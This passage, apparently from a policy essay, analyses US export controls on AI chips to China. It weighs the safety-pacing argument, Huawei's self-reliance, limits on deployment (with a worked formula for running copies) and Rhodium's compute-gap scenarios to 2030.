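The case for strict controls now also includes giving American labs time for safety work. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Rhodium, the two positions are connected because American labs can slow down only if Chinese labs do too. On this view, a seven-month lead is useful because it gives American labs up to seven months to work on safety.

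Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead. He therefore wants an international agreement. The lag formula supports his doubt that chips alone could provide enough time. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and efficiency threefold, a two-year lead would require about 98 times as much compute as China has, and a five-year lead about 95,000 times as much. Slower progress would lower those figures, but the United States cannot slow Chinese research just by slowing its own.

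Lifland does not reject export controls. If negotiations failed, he would want the United States to proceed as slowly as it could without losing to China, and to try to slow China down.

### Controls and Chinese self-reliance

Huang's warning about self-reliance has some support. Tech Policy Press's *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* reports that Huawei increased its research and production as Chinese companies grew unsure of American supplies, and that Huawei executives have openly acknowledged American policy's role.

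*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even on these assumptions, the total computing power of Huawei's output falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The 2026 figure matches Somala and Bye's estimate of one twenty-fifth.

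Both accounts can be right. Controls may have sped up Huawei's growth while Nvidia grew even faster. But Nvidia supplies most of the world, and China needs only enough chips for its own labs and users, so Huawei could meet Beijing's needs long before it caught up with Nvidia. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, published soon after the release of R1, observed that American policymakers already treated Chinese self-reliance as a given and an "implicitly accepted cost".

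Keeping China dependent also requires Beijing's agreement, which it withheld for large imports of the H200.

### Limiting how widely China can use AI

Two countries with equally good models may get very different amounts of work from them, because every running copy needs chips. Heim and Huang argued in January 2025 that controls can hardly stop an individual training run but can hold back a whole country's use of AI. They estimate that companies spend 60 to 80 percent of their compute on serving users, which makes that use a large target for controls. In a 2026 essay, Azhar and Petrovic assume that Chinese labs spend only about half of their compute this way.

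The Foundation for American Innovation compares China's position in AI to America's in drones, where the United States has excellent companies but cannot build drones by the million. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic also defends the controls on this ground in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He says that American hardware should not power Chinese data centers, whether the goal is to reach the frontier or to compete for customers abroad. Morrison Foerster describes the rules since 2022 as an effort to limit both the development and the deployment of Chinese frontier models. The November 2026 rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned users. That makes it harder for Chinese companies to serve customers from data centers there.

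The reply is that efficient inference and small models make scarce chips go further. The number of copies a fleet of chips can run at once is

copies = chips × tokens per second per chip / tokens per second per copy

Suppose one country has 400,000 chips for serving users and another has 50,000. Each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, and each copy of the model writes 50, so a chip can run 40 copies. Now suppose a new model of the same quality needs a quarter of the computation per token.

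| Case | Large fleet | Small fleet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both run the old model | 16 million copies | 2 million copies | 8 to 1 |
| Only the small fleet runs the new one | 16 million | 8 million | 2 to 1 |
| Both run the new one | 64 million | 8 million | 8 to 1 |

If the method spreads, the ratio between the two fleets stays the same, as in training. But a government may want copies for a job of limited size. If the job takes five million copies, the small fleet can't do it with the old model but can easily do it with the new one, whatever the large fleet does. The access effect therefore weakens limits on deployment as well as on training.

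Heim and Huang's example, mass surveillance, may be such a job. They thought a lack of compute could seriously hinder it, but would be much less of a barrier to uses that involve one person and one copy. Suppose a government wanted a model to read 10,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 1.4 billion people. An H800 in DeepSeek's service could read about 4,000 new tokens a second, so the job would take about 40,000 chips. V4.1-Flash does less than a quarter as much calculation per input token as V3, which might cut the number to about 9,000. China has far more chips than that. Analyzing video or reasoning at length about each person would take many more, so a shortage would still restrict the most intrusive kinds of surveillance.

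Other uses have no natural limit. In a contest between automated hackers and automated defenders, or between two countries' AI researchers, each side benefits from running more copies, and how much it benefits depends on how many the other side runs. Pilz and colleagues point out that even when models approach a performance ceiling, the side with more compute can run more copies or run them faster. The case for limiting deployment is strongest for these uses.

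For ordinary commercial work, the result depends on how strongly demand responds to price. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that if a car could go ten times as far on the same gas, large oil reserves would become more valuable. Under the formula for a fixed supply of chips, that is true only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the reserves would lose nine-tenths of their value, and a country without them would be at less of a disadvantage.

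Chip controls also do little to limit the use of Chinese models outside China. When DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, a company in Brazil or Germany can run the model on its own Nvidia chips. *Silent Saboteurs* describes this as the main consequence of R1, because it cast doubt on the hope that the United States could confine Chinese AI to China.

### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium's December note forecasts the compute gap to 2030 under two scenarios. In the transactional scenario, Chinese firms are allowed to rent computing power from American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, Washington cracks down on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The lags in parentheses come from the lag formula, not from Rhodium, and assume that compute grows 3.3-fold a year and efficiency threefold.

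| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly | Gap in 2030, if it expands quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 (10 months) | 5 to 1 (8 months) | 3 to 1 (6 months) |
| Strict | 12 to 1 (13 months) | 17 to 1 (15 months) | 5 to 1 (8 months) |

On the multiplier argument, these ratios translate fairly directly into a lead. Strict enforcement adds about three months to that lead in 2027. By 2030 it adds six or seven months if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly, or two or three if it expands quickly. The ratios would also apply to deployment. If American companies ran 16 million copies of a model, Chinese companies could run about 5.3 million at 3 to 1 and fewer than a million at 17 to 1. Even at 17 to 1, if efficiency tripled every year, Chinese companies could run a job that needs five million copies about 18 months later.

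If the modest form of the substitution argument is right, and good methods can make up for missing chips, the lag is shorter in every cell. A private twofold gain in efficiency would cut it by three to four months, enough to cancel all the benefit of strict enforcement in 2027. But a Chinese lab might well have made the same discovery under the transactional policy, in which case strict enforcement would still add three months to the lag.

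The ambitious form, that scarcity causes progress, has a larger effect because it changes which column applies. Suppose China's chip industry expands slowly if its firms can rent American machines, and quickly if they cannot. The gap in 2030 is then 5 to 1 under either policy. Strict enforcement would have given the United States a larger lead in 2027 but not the lasting advantage it was meant to secure. Under the transactional policy, American cloud companies would also control part of China's compute and could withdraw it in a crisis. Huang's side hopes to gain that leverage, though Chinese firms would have the same reason as before to build their own supply.

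The choice therefore depends heavily on which year matters more. Someone who expects AI to take over its own development in 2027 will want the 12-to-1 gap and care little about 2030. If they expect ordinary progress instead, they will care more about 2030, when the result depends largely on how fast China learns to make chips. Rhodium thinks the United States probably won't commit to either policy, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because influence in the White House keeps shifting. China would keep building its own chip industry, so the United States could suffer much of the harm from strict controls without ever getting the 12-to-1 lead.
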